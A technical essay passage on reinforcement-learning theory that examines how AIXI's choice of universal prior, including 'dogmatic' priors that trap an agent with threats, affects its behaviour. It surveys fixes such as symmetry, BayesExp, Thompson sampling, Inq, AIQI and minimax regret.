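Suppose we accept some reference machine anyway, and AIXI uses a machine that is close but not identical to it. We can then prove, in a few lines, a weak guarantee that limits how badly AIXI can do.

Let w be the reference prior and w′ the prior that AIXI actually uses, and suppose that for every environment ν

w′(ν) ≥ 2^(−a) · w(ν) and w(ν) ≥ 2^(−b) · w′(ν).

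By the invariance theorem, this holds if simulating the reference machine on AIXI's machine takes a program of *a* bits, and simulating AIXI's machine on the reference machine takes a program of *b* bits.

Write Υ and Υ′ for Legg–Hutter intelligence under w and w′. Let A be an AIXI for w, and A′ an AIXI for w′. Then

Υ(A′) ≥ 2^(−b) · Υ′(A′) ≥ 2^(−b) · Υ′(A) ≥ 2^(−(a+b)) · Υ(A).

Each outer step compares one policy's scores on the two scales. These steps hold because values are never negative, so shrinking every weight by at most some factor shrinks the score by at most that factor. The middle step holds because A′ has the highest score on its own scale.

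AIXI with the other prior therefore gets at least a fraction 2^(−(a+b)) of the top score. If each compiler is 10 bits long, this fraction is about one millionth. The bound guarantees half of the top score only if the two compilers total at most one bit.

No better bound holds in general. Suppose that in environment X, starting with action a earns 1 forever and starting with b earns nothing, while in Y the rewards are swapped. Let w give Y slightly more than 2^(−20) times the weight of X, and almost nothing to all other environments. If w′ divides the weight of X by 1,024 and multiplies that of Y by 1,024, Y has slightly more weight than X under w′. AIXI with prior w′ then starts with b, and its value measured under w is about a millionth of what starting with a would have given.

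The guarantee also holds after every history, because Bayes' rule multiplies an environment's weight by the same factor under both priors before rescaling. But it does not get stronger as evidence accumulates, whereas a predictor using the same two machines would eventually recover from a bad prior.

A better bound holds for the dogmatic prior. The threatening environment δ differs from the mixture ξ only by withholding rewards, so no policy has a higher value in δ than in ξ. A policy with score Υ on the original scale therefore scores between (ε/2) · Υ and (½ + ε/2) · Υ on the dogmatic one. By the same three steps as before, a dogmatic AIXI keeps at least a fraction ε/(1 + ε) of the top score on the original scale. With ε = 0.1 this is one eleventh, however foolish π is. A short compiler from U to the dogmatic machine thus gives some real protection against threats, if U itself is free of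 them.

### Averaging over all machines

Müller tried to avoid choosing a reference machine by averaging over all universal machines, with more weight on those that are easy to imitate. He defined a random walk among them. After a universal machine reads one bit, it behaves like some machine that has yet to read its first bit. If both possible bits lead to universal machines, the walk moves to each with probability one half. If only one does, the walk moves to that machine.

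From the rigged machine in Müller's example, the walk goes directly to the ordinary one, because a 0 leads to a machine that can only print s. The walk could return only if the random bits happened to form a compiler of about a million bits, so one would expect it to spend far more time at ordinary machines than at rigged ones. If the share of time spent at each machine settled to a fixed value, these values, called a stationary distribution, could serve as the machines' weights.

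Müller proved that no stationary distribution exists. His proof uses an infinite series of universal machines M₁, M₂, M₃, .... Machine Mᵢ reads the next i bits. If they are all zeros, it turns into an ordinary universal machine, and otherwise it turns into the next machine in the series. The walk moves from M₁ to M₂ with probability 1/2, from M₂ to M₃ with probability 3/4, and from M₃ to M₄ with probability 7/8. A walk that starts at M₁ therefore never returns with probability at least the product of all these probabilities, which is about 0.289, and this rules out a stationary distribution. Müller compares M₁ to a computer virus, since each machine in the series mostly produces slightly modified copies of itself.

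Some smaller sets of machines do have a stationary distribution. In Müller's example, every machine in the set resets to one fixed machine whenever a certain string of bits appears in its input. Random input eventually contains that string, so the walk keeps returning to that machine. But one has to choose both the string and the machine that the others reset to, and different choices give different weights.

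Müller also gives a more general reason for the failure. Given any set of machines that works, we can rename all their outputs using a computable permutation of the strings. The renamed machines imitate each other exactly as the originals did, so they form an equally good set, but a string that was simple for the original machines may be complex for the renamed ones. He argues that any other attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will fail because of this ambiguity.

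This is a strong argument against finding a natural machine by mathematics alone. It is somewhat weaker for agents than for strings, because the rewards in an agent's input have a fixed meaning. Renaming observations may be harmless, but a reward of 1 is always better than a reward of 0.

### Small machines and a practical test

Legg and Hutter hoped that measurements of highly intelligent agents would not differ much between simple machines. Restricting the machine's size does make deliberate rigging harder, since it excludes machines that contain a million random bits. But making an ordinary machine dogmatic about the left arm increases its size only slightly. There are also many ways to measure size, such as the number of internal states or the length of a description in some language, and the smallest machine by one measure may not be the smallest by another.

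Before running a practical test, Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, considered which environments different machines would emphasise. A machine resembling the programming language Lisp would give more weight to environments that are easy to describe with lists. A very simple machine would favour small abstract and logical puzzles, like those in some IQ tests. Legg and Veness thought that a complex machine, if used, should resemble the real world, so that each challenge would be as likely in the test as in reality. Such a machine is much harder to build, so they began with a simple one.

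Legg and Veness chose BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, and added an instruction that produces random symbols. Each environment was a randomly generated BF program. On each turn, the program read the agent's actions and had up to 1,000 computing steps to print a reward and an observation. Generating programs at random makes short ones more common, so they did not have to calculate each environment's shortest description. An extra first bit determined whether to reverse the sign of all rewards, and they ran each program both ways. An agent that acts at random therefore scores zero on average.

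Legg and Veness compared six agents, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs. The simplest acted at random, and the next chose whichever action had earned the most reward so far, except for occasional random tries. Three were versions of Q-learning, a standard method that learns how much reward to expect from each action after each observation. The last was MC-AIXI, a practical approximation to AIXI. In episodes of 100,000 steps, the agents ranked as Legg and Veness expected, with MC-AIXI at the top. In shorter episodes, MC-AIXI did comparatively worse because it learns slowly, but the order of the others did not change. The results also changed little when Legg and Veness varied the number of symbols or swapped the positions of reward and observation.

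They call this "one data point" but are encouraged that BF was the first and only machine they tried. The result suggests that a machine that ranks ordinary learning agents sensibly is not hard to find. It is weaker evidence about which prior AIXI should use, because none of the six agents had a rigged prior, and MC-AIXI bases its forecasts on recent context instead of weighing BF programs.

Legg and Veness also write that AIXI would score highly on any machine if it could train on sample environments before the test. But a dogmatic AIXI will follow π during both training and the test, as long as π yields enough reward.

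### Symmetry between reward and punishment

Alexander and Hutter propose a more specific requirement, symmetry, to answer Leike and Hutter's question about what makes a universal machine desirable. They let rewards range from −1 to 1 and give every environment a mirror image, in which each reward has the opposite sign. A machine is symmetric if the shortest description of every environment is the same length as the shortest description of its mirror image.

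Any universal machine can easily be made symmetric by requiring each program to start with an extra bit that specifies whether to reverse the rewards, as in the BF test. On a symmetric machine, an agent altered to mistake punishments for rewards gets exactly the negative of the original agent's score.

Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*, strengthen the case for this requirement. They prove that it is equivalent to one that sounds weaker, which is that an agent should score zero if swapping rewards and punishments would not change its behaviour. Given any agent and its mirror image, a third agent can toss a coin at the start to decide which of them to imitate from then on. The third agent behaves the same way when rewards and punishments are swapped, so it must score zero. Its score is also the average of the other two agents'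 scores, so those must be equal and opposite.

Hell now means a reward of −1 forever, and heaven means a reward of 1 forever. By symmetry, every environment in which pulling the right arm leads to hell has an equally probable counterpart in which it leads to heaven. Their effects on the expected reward cancel out, at least before the agent has seen any rewards.

They need not cancel for long. Suppose that in the threatening environment the left arm pays 0.2 at every step. In its mirror image the left arm then pays −0.2, while the right arm leads to heaven. If these are the only two possibilities, pulling right immediately is worth 0 on average. With γ = 0.9, pulling left once to find out which environment it is, then acting accordingly, is worth

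½ · 0.2 + ½ · (0.1 · (−0.2) + 0.9 · 1) = 0.54.

So AIXI pulls left. If it gets a reward of 0.2, this rules out the promise and leaves only the threat. If we now add the other environments, and the threat has ten times the combined weight of those that fit the history so far, pulling right is worth at most 1/11 − 10/11, or about −0.82, while always pulling left is worth at least 0.09. AIXI therefore pulls left forever, even if the right arm would give a reward of 1 at every step.

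The prior in this example is symmetric because the threat and its mirror image have the same initial weight. It still defeats the purpose of the requirement because it ties the threat to good early rewards and the promise to bad ones. Adding the extra bit to a dogmatic machine gives such a prior, since Alexander and Hutter's construction works on any machine.

Symmetry does make a threat ineffective if all rewards so far have been zero. Such a history is its own mirror image, so every environment still has the same weight as its mirror image, which makes the expected next reward zero for every action. A threat can therefore work only after a nonzero reward has distinguished it from the matching promise.

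Alexander and Hutter mention a similar symmetry for actions, under which relabelling the actions does not change the length of an environment's description. This would pair a threat against leaving the left arm with an equally probable threat against leaving the right one, so AIXI would have no preference for its first pull. But if AIXI happened to pull left and received 0.2, only the threat against leaving the left arm would remain, and AIXI could be stuck there as before.

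### Is the choice of machine arbitrary?

Some philosophers think the choice of machine is a problem even for pure prediction, where there are no actions or traps. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) considers a sequence that begins with ten zeros. In an ordinary programming language, the shortest program for an endless series of zeros is shorter than the one for ten zeros followed by ones. In a "gruesome" language, the program for ten zeros followed by ones is shorter, so a predictor that uses this language expects a one next. (The name comes from Nelson Goodman's puzzle about why we expect emeralds to stay green rather than be "grue", meaning green if already observed and blue otherwise.) Neth argues that without a reason to prefer the ordinary language, the theory gives no reason to expect another zero.

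The usual reply is that different universal priors almost surely come to agree as data accumulate. Neth objects that this applies only to the exact priors, which no one can compute. Any computable approximation gives probability zero to some computable sequence. One such sequence starts with a 0 and always continues with a bit to which the approximation gives a probability of at most one half. Two approximations may rule out different sequences, and they can then disagree forever. Defenders of Solomonoff's method can therefore appeal to convergence or to computable approximations, but not both.

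The argument that different priors eventually lead to the same predictions fails even for ideal AIXI, because two AIXIs with different priors can disagree forever about an action that neither tries.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, doubts that naturalness is a separate standard. He cites a theorem that, for prediction, universal machines and computable weightings of the hypotheses define exactly the same mixtures, so choosing a machine is just another way of choosing weights. There may be good independent arguments for one machine, he writes, but they "look suspiciously like arguments for particular inductive biases". He also notes that Solomonoff's predictor is reliable because it gives positive weight to every possibility in its class, and that a preference for short programs adds nothing to the proof. Dogmatic priors give every environment positive weight too, so this property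 can't rule them out.

A more favourable view is that the machine should be biased, because it should reflect what we already know. Solomonoff came to regard choosing the machine as a legitimate way to supply background knowledge. Peter Sunehag and Hutter argued in 2014 that we should look for a machine on which the actual environment and good policies have short programs. Leike and Hutter credit them with anticipating the danger of bad machines.

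Choosing a machine to fit what is known about the environment seems the most sensible way to use the theory. Someone who knows that an agent will play a bandit can choose a machine on which bandits have short programs and threats of hell have long ones. A dogmatic prior then counts as false background knowledge and is objectionable for the same reason as any other false assumption. But the designer has to get this right in advance, because AIXI may never take the action that would reveal a mistake. Learning a better machine from experience does not fully solve this, because the agent's current machine determines which experiences it seeks.

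### Weakness instead of simplicity

*The Wrong Razor* (2026) rejects the search for a natural measure of simplicity. It includes a result about Ockham priors, which give a hypothesis weight 2^(−n) if its codeword is n bits long. For any finite set of hypotheses, every prior that gives each one positive weight is within a factor of two of an Ockham prior for some code.

A standard method from coding theory shows why. It gives a hypothesis of weight p a codeword of log₂(1/p) bits, rounded up. Such a code always exists if the weights total at most 1, and rounding up reduces each weight by less than a factor of two. For example, a dogmatic prior with ε = 0.1 gives the threat a weight of 10/11 and the original mixture 1/11. Their codewords are 1 bit and 4 bits long, which give weights of 1/2 and 1/16. The threat is now eight times as probable as the original mixture instead of ten times, and its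 shorter codeword makes it count as the simpler hypothesis. A preference for short descriptions therefore excludes hardly anything unless the code is also fixed. An April version of *The Wrong Razor* adds that the ranking of policies still depends on the reference machine, even if a natural one is chosen.

The proposed replacement is to prefer the weakest correct description rather than the shortest. A description is weaker if it is compatible with more further commitments, so an agent that adopts it keeps more options open. Bennett (2023) had already argued that the weakest hypothesis, not the shortest, is the most likely to generalise. *The Wrong Razor* reports that weakness, unlike length, stays the same under every recoding. It also reports that choosing the weakest correct description is optimal if the requirements the agent has not yet seen are exchangeable, which roughly means that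 relabelling them would not change their probabilities.

This removes the dependence on a code, but exchangeability is also an assumption about which futures are probable. Someone who holds the dogmatic prior would reject it, because under that prior, being required to keep pulling the left arm is far more likely than being required to switch to the right one.

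## Can added exploration free an agent from its prior?

A natural universal machine, symmetry and weakness are all attempts to give AIXI a better prior. Another approach keeps the prior but changes how the agent acts on it. If an agent with a dogmatic prior sometimes pulled the right arm of the bandit anyway, it would learn that this does not lead to hell.

Several agents explore in this way, and they provably come to act about as well as possible in every computable environment. This property is called asymptotic optimality, and its definition doesn't involve a prior.

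### Three kinds of asymptotic optimality

Write V*(μ | h) for the highest value that any policy can achieve in environment μ after history h. The gap of a policy π after h is

V*(μ | h) − V(π, μ | h).

A policy is asymptotically optimal in a class of environments if this gap shrinks to zero in each of them as the policy's own history grows. Both values start from the history the agent has reached, so earlier losses don't count, and an agent that has landed in hell has a gap of zero.

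*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defined a strong and a weak version of asymptotic optimality. The strong version requires the gap between the optimal value and the agent's value to converge to zero with probability 1. The weak version requires this only of the average gap over all steps so far, so the agent may make serious mistakes forever if the fraction of time they take up goes to zero. Leike also studied asymptotic optimality in mean, which requires the expected gap to converge to zero. This also allows serious mistakes forever, if their probability goes to zero.

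The strong version implies the other two, but neither of those implies the other. Suppose the gap is always 0.5 at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and zero at all other steps. The average gap shrinks to zero but the expected gap does not, so the policy is weakly optimal but not optimal in mean. Now suppose time is divided into blocks, with block n running from step 2ⁿ to just before step 2ⁿ⁺¹. In each block, independently, the gap is 0.5 throughout with probability 1/n and zero otherwise. The expected gap shrinks to zero, so the policy is optimal in mean. But because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, infinitely many blocks have a gap of 0.5 with probability 1. The average gap is at least 0.25 at the end of each of these blocks, so the policy is not weakly optimal.

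Unlike Pareto optimality, all three versions exclude foolish policies. A policy that always pulls the left arm fails in any bandit whose right arm gives more reward, and so does one that chooses between the arms by coin toss forever.

### Why AIXI settles for good enough

Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Orseau (2010), in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, refuted this for every prior fixed in advance. Leike gives a short proof of a version of this result that rules out all three kinds of asymptotic optimality.

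In one environment μ, the agent has two actions. Action b always gives a reward of 0.5. Action a starts an excursion, during which the agent gets no reward and cannot return to b. An excursion that starts at step t lasts for the effective horizon with ε = 1/t. With γ = 0.9, this is 44 steps at step 100 and 66 steps at step 1,000. An agent that starts an excursion at step t therefore has a value of at most 1/t.

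Suppose AIXI made infinitely many excursions. By on-policy convergence, its forecast of its own value approaches the true value, so its forecasts at the start of successive excursions would approach zero. But μ is deterministic and fits everything the agent sees, so its weight never falls below its initial weight w(μ). Staying with b earns 0.5 in μ, so whenever the agent can choose b, the best forecast under the mixture is at least w(μ)/2. This contradicts the forecasts approaching zero, so after some step t₀ AIXI never takes action a again.

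Let ν be an environment that behaves like μ until t₀, after which action a gives a reward of 1 at every step. AIXI never tries a after t₀, so it sees the same history as in μ and keeps choosing b. It receives 0.5 per step forever, when it could receive 1.

Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". AIXI's decision is reasonable by its own standards. At step 1,000, an excursion gives up 99.9 per cent of the agent's value in μ, so trying a is worthwhile only if the chance that it now gives a reward of 1 is about one half or more. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so AIXI never checks whether a gives that reward.

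Some universal priors, such as the dogmatic prior, make AIXI fail. Orseau's theorem shows that for every universal prior there is an environment in which AIXI fails, so choosing a better universal machine can't make AIXI asymptotically optimal.

### When a Bayesian agent explores enough

The result depends on the size of the class. For some smaller classes, an agent that simply maximises value in a mixture is asymptotically optimal, by Hutter's self-optimising theorem.

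Let B be an agent that maximises value in a mixture over some class, and let h be a growing history in the true environment μ. Suppose there are policies π₁, π₂, π₃, … such that, on this history, the gap of πₜ at step t shrinks to zero in every environment ν of the class. Then B's gap in μ shrinks to zero as well. The proof rests on the inequality

w(μ | h) · [V*(μ | h) − V(B, μ | h)] ≤ Σ w(ν | h) · [V*(ν | h) − V(πₜ, ν | h)],

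where w(ν | h) is the weight of ν after h. The left-hand side is one term of B's average gap over all environments. B has the highest average value, so its average gap is at most that of πₜ, which is the right-hand side. This shrinks to zero by assumption, and with probability 1 the weight of the true environment does not, so B's gap in μ must.

Leike calls the theorem a source of great confusion because it is easy to overlook which policy generates the history. If another policy has explored thoroughly, B can use the resulting history to act well, but this does not imply that B would have explored thoroughly by itself. Showing that B is asymptotically optimal requires policies πₜ that succeed on the histories B produces.

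Such policies exist for ergodic Markov decision processes with finitely many states, if the effective horizon grows without limit. In a Markov decision process the latest observation contains everything relevant, and "ergodic" means the agent keeps coming back to every state whatever it does. Let πₜ forget the history at step t, explore from scratch, and then act on what it has found. Suppose the exploration takes 1,000 steps. With discounts of 1/t², those steps carry about 0.1 per cent of the remaining weight when the agent starts at step one million, so πₜ loses almost nothing. With γ = 0.99, they carry more than 99.99 per cent of the weight at any time. The argument then fails, and a dogmatic prior can trap the agent even in this simple class.

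The exception applies only if every process in the agent's mixture is ergodic. AIXI's mixture also includes non-ergodic processes, so AIXI has no such guarantee even if the actual environment is ergodic.

### BayesExp

An asymptotically optimal agent for the full class of environments has to keep exploring, because an environment can change after the agent stops. Leike adds that the agent must sometimes explore for an entire effective horizon. For example, a path may give no reward for 43 steps and then a high reward, which the agent would not discover by trying only the first few steps.

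Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, from his 2013 doctoral thesis, alternates between AIXI and an agent that seeks only information, meaning an expected reduction in its uncertainty about which environment it is in. Flipping a coin that the agent already knows is fair therefore gives it no information.

BayesExp uses a threshold εₜ that slowly falls to zero. At step t, it calculates the most information any policy is expected to gain over the effective horizon for εₜ. If that amount exceeds εₜ, BayesExp follows the most informative policy for that whole horizon. Otherwise, it takes one step as AIXI would, then checks again.

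Lattimore proved that BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal in any countable class of environments, provided that the effective horizon never shrinks and that the horizon for εₜ, divided by εₜ, grows more slowly than t. The second condition keeps the share of time spent exploring small. Suppose, as a rough example, that the agent has 20 bits to learn and the threshold stays at 0.01 bits. It can then go through about 2,000 phases of exploration on average. With γ = 0.9, each phase lasts 44 steps, for a total of 88,000 steps, which is less than 1 per cent of the first ten million.

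Geometric discounting meets the condition if εₜ falls slowly enough, for example as 1/√t. Discounts of 1/t² don't meet it, because the horizon then grows in proportion to t. Each full exploration therefore takes up a fixed share of the time elapsed so far, and the average gap can't converge to zero. Lattimore and Hutter proved that with the similar discounts 1/(t(t + 1)), no deterministic policy is even weakly optimal in all computable environments.

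### Thompson sampling

William Thompson proposed a much simpler method for bandits in 1933, and Leike adapted it to general environments. The agent draws one environment at random, using its current weights as probabilities. It follows that environment's best policy for one effective horizon, again with an εₜ that falls to zero, and then draws another environment.

The agent explores without an explicit rule for it, whenever it draws a wrong environment whose best policy leads somewhere new. An environment that predicts more reward than the true one can give loses weight when the agent acts on it and gets less. One that predicts too little may keep its weight when the agent acts on it, since the agent may get exactly the predicted reward. But it loses weight when the agent draws a better environment and earns more than the first one predicted. The true environment has positive weight, so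 the agent keeps drawing it from time to time.

This explanation can be turned into a proof for deterministic environments, and Leike uses a different argument to cover random ones. He shows that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean in any countable class, with no condition on how the horizon grows. From this result, he also derives a regret bound for recoverable environments.

Thompson sampling works even under a dogmatic prior. In the earlier bandit with ε = 0.1, the threatening environment δ has weight 10/11, and environments where the right arm always gives a reward of 1 have 30 per cent of the rest. Each time a Thompson agent draws an environment, it therefore has a probability of 0.3/11, or about 2.7 per cent, of drawing one where the right arm is optimal. If it draws a new environment every 44 steps, it will first pull the right arm after about 1,600 steps on average.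 The reward of 1 then rules out both δ and the environments where the right arm gives no reward, so the agent stays with the right arm.

Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal, because it sticks to a plan. In Leike's example, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, and a detour might lead to a higher reward but doesn't. After one step on the detour without reward, the best policy is to turn back, which has value 0.45 with γ = 0.9. The agent still acts as if the environment it sampled were the true one, so it takes a second step without reward, and its value is at most 0.405. This gap of at least 0.045 recurs forever, although its probability at any given step shrinks to zero.

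Exploration can also reduce reward. Suppose one arm gives a reward of 0.99, one of 100 other arms gives 1, and the rest give nothing. With γ = 0.9 and equal weights for the 100 possibilities, AIXI stays with the 0.99 arm and loses a total of 1 over 100 steps relative to the best arm. A Thompson agent tries about 50 arms before it finds the best one and loses about 50. It does better than AIXI in the long run, but its early performance is poor when judged by the prior.

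### The 2015 table and the 2011 theorem

A table of optimality notions in Leike and Hutter's 2015 paper lists strong asymptotic optimality as impossible, based on Lattimore and Hutter's 2011 theorem. This needs correcting because Lattimore and Hutter define a policy as a function from histories to actions, so their theorem covers only deterministic policies, even though they write in their abstract that "no agent" can satisfy the strong version.

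The proof uses two actions, up and down. In environment μ, up always gives a reward of 0.5 and down always gives 0. With γ = 0.9, a deterministic policy that is about to choose down three times in a row has a value of at most 0.5 × 0.729, or about 0.36. If the policy is strongly optimal, its value must approach 0.5, so after some step T it never chooses down three times in a row. A second environment is identical except that, from T onwards, the third down in a row gives a reward of 1, and so does every later down. The policy never discovers this and gets at most 0.5 per step. Choosing down forever has value 0.81, so the policy's value stays at least 0.31 below the optimum from then on.

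The argument doesn't hold for a policy that randomises. Its value is an average over its own future choices, so a small chance of a run of actions that loses reward lowers the value only slightly. If that chance shrinks slowly enough, the agent can make such runs infinitely often while its value approaches 0.5.

In his thesis, a year after the table appeared, Leike stressed that the theorem holds only for deterministic policies. Whether any randomising policy could be strongly optimal in all computable environments remained open until 2019.

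### Inq

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) settled the question in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* with an agent called Inq (Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner).

A fixed exploration schedule would not be enough. An agent that explores independently at each step t with probability 1/t does so infinitely often, because these probabilities have an infinite sum. But the probability of exploring at two consecutive steps is about 1/t², which has a finite sum, so the agent would explore for two steps in a row only finitely often. Inq instead bases its probability of exploring on how much it has left to learn.

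At each step, Inq considers "expeditions" of every length m. An expedition is a plan for the next m steps that maximises the expected information gain. Inq also considers continuing each expedition that it could have begun up to m − 1 steps ago. It takes the next action of a given expedition with probability

min{1/(m²(m + 1)), η · G},

where G is the information the expedition was expected to yield when it began, and η is a positive constant. With the remaining probability, Inq does what AIXI would do. The first term in the brackets keeps the total probability of exploring from exceeding 1. It limits a one-step expedition to probability 1/2 and each step of a two-step expedition to 1/12.

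Inq never commits to finishing an expedition but must choose it again at every step, so it completes a two-step expedition with probability at most 1/144. This seemingly wasteful procedure avoids the problem in Leike's example. If an agent were bound to a long expedition, its value would drop each time it set out.

Cohen and colleagues proved that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including random ones, if its effective horizon is bounded. The horizon is bounded under geometric discounting but not with discounts of 1/t².

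The proof also uses a prior with finite entropy, so the expected information needed to identify the environment is finite. To ensure this, Cohen and colleagues make the weights proportional to 2^(−(1+c)K) for some positive c, which fall slightly faster than 2^(−K).

Since the total information is finite, the amount Inq expects to learn from every expedition of a given length shrinks to zero. The mixture must then predict the results of all such expeditions almost correctly. Inq's forecasts therefore become reliable even for policies other than its own, unlike AIXI's, so the action that looks best under the mixture is nearly the best in the true environment. The probability of exploring also shrinks to zero, so Inq almost always takes that action.

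Dogmatic priors can meet these conditions. In the version that gives every environment a twin, the twins add at most one bit to the prior's entropy, so if the entropy was finite before, it stays finite and Inq escapes the dogmatic prior.

Inq is incomputable, and this is unavoidable because for any computable deterministic policy, there is a computable environment that gives a reward of 1 for every action except the one the policy takes. Cohen and colleagues note that a simple modification extends this argument to randomising policies. They also tentatively suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in all computable environments.

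### Inq in a grid world

Cohen and colleagues also tested an approximation of Inq against approximations of BayesExp and Thompson sampling. The agents moved around grids of 10 × 10 or 20 × 20 cells. One cell contained a dispenser, which gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 when the agent entered it. All agents used γ = 0.99, planned six steps ahead and sampled 600 possible futures for each decision. The results were averages over 50 runs.

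On the small grid, the three agents performed about equally well. On the large grid, Inq matched BayesExp and did better than Thompson sampling. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the Thompson agent often drew an environment whose dispenser was more than six steps away, so it found no reward within its planning range and moved at random. Inq and BayesExp always had a reason to visit cells they had not seen.

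Inq's advantage over Thompson sampling may therefore owe more to the short planning range than to the theory, since the effective horizon for γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01 is 459 steps. The experiment shows that Inq's exploration method is practical with a small class of environments, but it did not test whether Inq recovers from a bad prior, because none of the agents had one.

### Exploring at a fixed rate

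BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq all keep a weighted list of environments. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, describe AIQI, an agent that instead predicts its own future reward directly. For each action, it forecasts the discounted reward over the next H steps by weighting many possible predictors, as AIXI weights environments. It chooses a random action with a fixed probability τ and otherwise takes the action with the highest forecast.

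Kim and Lee prove an approximate form of strong optimality. For any ε above zero, one can set AIQI's parameters so that, with probability 1, its gap eventually stays below any margin larger than ε. For example, with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, choosing at random once in 1,000 steps and forecasting rewards over 66 steps is enough. Some gap may always remain because the agent never stops exploring. They give the main proof for geometric discounting and extend it to discounts that fall faster.

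The proof requires a "grain of truth", meaning that AIQI's predictors must include the one that correctly describes the rewards AIQI will get in the true environment. These rewards depend on AIQI's own behaviour, which depends on its predictors, so the condition is circular. Kim and Lee satisfy it with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can call the device.

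Kim and Lee apply the same method to Self-AIXI, an agent proposed in 2023 that learns one model of its environment and another of its own behaviour. It chooses the action that looks best assuming it will then behave as its self-model predicts. The original proof of its optimality relied on assumptions that Kim and Lee consider unjustified. They add random exploration at a fixed rate and prove approximate asymptotic optimality without those assumptions.

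Blind exploration can be extremely slow. In the example with ε = 0.1, the alternative plans in the proof are about 38 steps long. If there are two actions and AIQI prefers the wrong one throughout, the chance of completing such a plan by accident is 0.0005^38, or about one in 10^125. The theorem only requires this chance to be positive. Inq and BayesExp would choose such a plan deliberately if they expected to learn from it.

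AIQI also lacks the self-optimising property. If it learns from a history produced by another policy, it may learn the value of each action assuming that policy continues, which can differ from the action's value if the best policy follows. An agent that models the environment can distinguish the two. On its own histories, however, AIQI eventually comes within ε of the best value in both the true environment and the mixture ξ, so its exploration does not permanently keep it from coming close to AIXI's standard.

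### What still depends on the prior

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, including Hutter, accept that a bad universal prior can keep AIXI from ever acting optimally, and give the dogmatic prior as a notable example. They write that good exploration, such as Thompson sampling, can alleviate the problem. Exploration only alleviates it because it makes the effect of a bad prior temporary but does not limit how long that effect lasts.

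Each of these guarantees holds for every prior that meets the conditions of its theorem, so nobody has to decide which universal machine is natural. For BayesExp and Thompson sampling, the prior must give every environment in the class positive weight. Inq's proof also requires finite entropy, and AIQI's guarantee requires its grain-of-truth condition. But the agents still use their priors to decide what to try and when, so the time they take to converge depends on the prior.

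In the bandit with ε = 0.1, the Thompson agent needed about 1,600 steps to try the right arm. With ε equal to one in a million, only about one in 3.3 million draws would give an environment where the right arm is the better choice. The agent draws once every 44 steps, so it would take more than 140 million steps on average to get one. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, for any number of steps there is a universal prior under which the agent will probably still be pulling the left arm after that many steps.

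The prior delays BayesExp in a different way. If the only possibilities are those in the bandit example, the agent expects to learn about 0.52 bits from finding out the truth about the right arm when ε = 0.1. With a threshold of 1/√t, it would investigate by step 4. When ε is one in a million, the agent is so sure of the threat that it expects to learn only about 0.00002 bits, and the threshold doesn't fall that low until about step two billion.

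For Inq, the proof bounds the expected sum, over all time steps, of the squared probability of making a one-step expedition. This sum is at most η times the entropy of the prior, divided by w(μ). With η = 1, an entropy of 20 bits and w(μ) = 2^(−20), the bound allows about two billion steps at which the probability is 0.1 or more. If a worse prior makes w(μ) a thousand times smaller, the bound becomes a thousand times larger. This is only an upper limit, and Inq may learn much faster.

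A bad prior thus harms an exploring agent far more than it harms a predictor. Dividing the prior's weight on the truth by a million adds about 20 to the bound on Solomonoff's prediction errors, but multiplies both the bound on Inq's exploration and the Thompson agent's wait in the bandit by roughly a million.

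## Can a worst-case or regret criterion replace the prior?

An exploring agent can eventually escape a bad prior, but the prior still affects how long that takes. Worst-case criteria don't weight environments, and they count performance from the first step. They score each policy by its performance in the environment where it does worst, and select the policy with the best score.

One such criterion, maximin value, recommends the policy whose lowest value in any environment is highest. Another, minimax regret, compares a policy with the best one for each environment. The regret of π in environment ν is

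V*(ν) − V(π, ν),

where V*(ν) is the highest value that any policy has in ν at the start. Minimax regret recommends the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

Both criteria give sensible results in small classes. In the earlier example with two heaven and hell environments and a third action c, the coin toss is best under both criteria. Its lowest value is 0.5, compared with 0.4 for c and 0 for a or b. Its maximum regret is 0.5, compared with 0.6 for c and 1 for a or b.

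Maximin value cannot rank policies if the class contains an environment that is hell from the start, because every policy has value 0 there. Removing that environment does not help. Another environment gives a single reward of 1 at step 100, which is worth about 0.000003 with γ = 0.9, and others give their only reward even later. No policy can therefore guarantee a value above 0.

Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, point out the same problem and use regret instead. Every policy has regret 0 in hell, because no policy can do better there, so hell no longer determines how policies compare.

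Minimax regret can settle a choice that Pareto optimality left open. In the earlier example with one paying action out of three and γ = 0.9, any fixed order of trying the actions has regret 0.19 if the paying action comes last. Choosing the order at random has value (1 + 0.9 + 0.81)/3, or about 0.90, whichever action pays, so its regret is always about 0.10. No policy has a smaller maximum regret.

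### A hidden sequence of actions

Over all computable environments, minimax regret recommends tossing a coin. We can derive this directly.

Suppose the agent has two actions and the environment has a hidden sequence of them. The reward is 1 as long as the agent's actions match the sequence, and 0 forever after the first mismatch. A policy that follows the sequence has value 1.

Now take any policy, and let the hidden action at each step be the one that this policy is less likely to take, given that it has matched the sequence so far. The policy then matches the first t actions with probability at most 2^(−t), so its value is at most

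(1 − γ) · (1/2 + γ/4 + γ²/8 + …) = (1 − γ)/(2 − γ).

With γ = 0.99 this is 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099. Every policy therefore has a worst-case regret of at least about 0.990.

The hidden sequence must be computable, even if the policy is not. But a program can store the first 1,000 hidden actions and then repeat a fixed action. The policy reaches step 1,000 without a mismatch with probability at most 2^(−1000), so the later steps hardly matter. As the stored sequence grows, the bound holds exactly in the limit.

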